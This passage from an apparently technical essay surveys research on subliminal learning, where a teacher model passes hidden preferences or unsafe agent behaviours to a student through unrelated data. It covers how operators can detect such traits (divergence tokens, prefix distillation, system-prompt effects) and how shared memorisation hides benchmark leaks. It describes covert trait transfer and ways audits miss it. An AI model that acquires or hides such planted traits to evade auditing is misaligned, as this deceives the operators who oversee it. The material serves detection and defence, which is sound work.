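A single answer provides only weak evidence. An answer's gap before training correlated only slightly (0.05 to 0.27) with its effect on the student in one training step. When Liu and colleagues sorted answers into ten groups by gap and trained a student on each group, the group's average gap correlated at 0.77 to 0.85 with the student's change after 200 steps.

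Much of the signal is in a few tokens. Schrodi and colleagues identified "divergence tokens", the rare positions where teachers with different biases would choose different next tokens. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports their finding that excluding these tokens from training mostly prevents the transfer. The average divergence over a whole list could therefore be small even though the list transmits the trait.

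Transfer is usually weak or absent unless the teacher and student share a base model. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) explain this by showing that the instruction given to the teacher acts much like a fixed vector added to the teacher's activations. The student learns a similar vector from the teacher's numbers, but a model with different internal representations cannot use the same pattern.

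It is uncertain how often this happens in practice. Nief and colleagues call it an artefact of LoRA because it disappeared when they trained all the weights, and Blank and colleagues also found it only with low-rank training. But Cloud and colleagues consistently found it in OpenAI models they trained through the company's service, whose methods are not public.

### Looking for the trait on ordinary prompts

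Inspecting the training text is unreliable. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that a preference can survive even when the preferred word never appears as a training target. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, had more success by comparing the meanings of suspect texts with those of clean ones. Their method identified the topic of the bias with a correlation of 0.83 when they knew which teacher model the attacker had used, but only 0.46 when they did not.

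An operator can instead compare the student with its base model. In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) found that the trait does affect output probabilities on unrelated prompts. They gave a Llama model a hidden preference for owls or for Fanta by training it to match a biased teacher's probabilities, and chose versions that showed the preference only on relevant questions. They then added a small prefix to the base model and trained it to minimise the KL divergence from the student on 5,000 unrelated prompts. The prefix was too small to reproduce every change, so it mainly captured the strongest one, and the base model with the prefix showed the preference openly in its text.

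| Hidden preference | Sessions in which an auditing program found it, suspect model | After adding the prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Owls | 37% | 70% |
| Fanta | 33% | 100% |

The KL divergence alone would not have identified the preference, because fine-tuning on harmless data also changes a model's probabilities. The method requires a clean base model and access to the suspect model's probabilities. It may work best on traits implanted by an instruction, which a prefix resembles. When Talaei and colleagues used LoRA instead of a prefix, the detection rate for owls fell to 10%, and they attribute the difference to this resemblance.

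A large difference may also reveal little about the trait. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) compares plans from a biased teacher and its base model after filtering. Word count alone separated them perfectly (AUC 1.000), because the teacher wrote about 9 to 14 words per plan and the base model about 65. An operator would notice this difference but could easily mistake it for a harmless change in style.

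A trait can go undetected even when the prompts are about the right subject. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student trained with its default system prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favourite animals, up from 8.9% before training, but in only 12.9% when the system prompt was empty. If we compare only whether an answer mentions a wolf, the JSD from the 8.9% baseline is 0.160 bits with the default prompt and 0.003 bits with the empty one. An operator should therefore test with the system prompts used in training as well as the ones users will encounter.

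The student may also acquire a related trait instead of the teacher's own. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that a teacher with one trait is more likely to produce a student with another if the two traits lead to similar output distributions on the number lists. Comparing members on the kind of text used in training could therefore help an operator decide which traits to test for.

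### When every member has seen the same data

As with shared mistakes, the JSD is zero if every member has memorised the same answer. An operator who compares only newer models could miss a shared leak. In the comparison by Senatorov and colleagues, Gemma has the lowest GSM8K score of the four newer models and might seem clean, but its score is 16 times Pythia's. Reddy and Karmakar also found signs of memorisation in all six of their models, on 66 to 77% of the MMLU questions tested. That evidence is weaker because one of their two tests asked for a missing word, which a model can often guess from the rest of the question.

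Generated data creates the same problem. If all the members share a base model and train on the same teacher's outputs, they may all acquire the same trait. A member with a different base model is less likely to acquire it.

A shared leak can even reduce divergence. Suppose two clean members assign the four answer options probabilities of (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2), for a JSD of 0.049 bits. After both memorise the published answers, their JSD is zero on those questions but still 0.049 bits on fresh ones. An operator who watches only for increases would miss this, but could catch it by checking whether members agree unusually well on published questions. Adding an older model that predates the questions would make the divergence visible again. Older models are usually weaker, though, so the operator would still need matched fresh questions to distinguish the effect of memorisation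 from a difference in ability.
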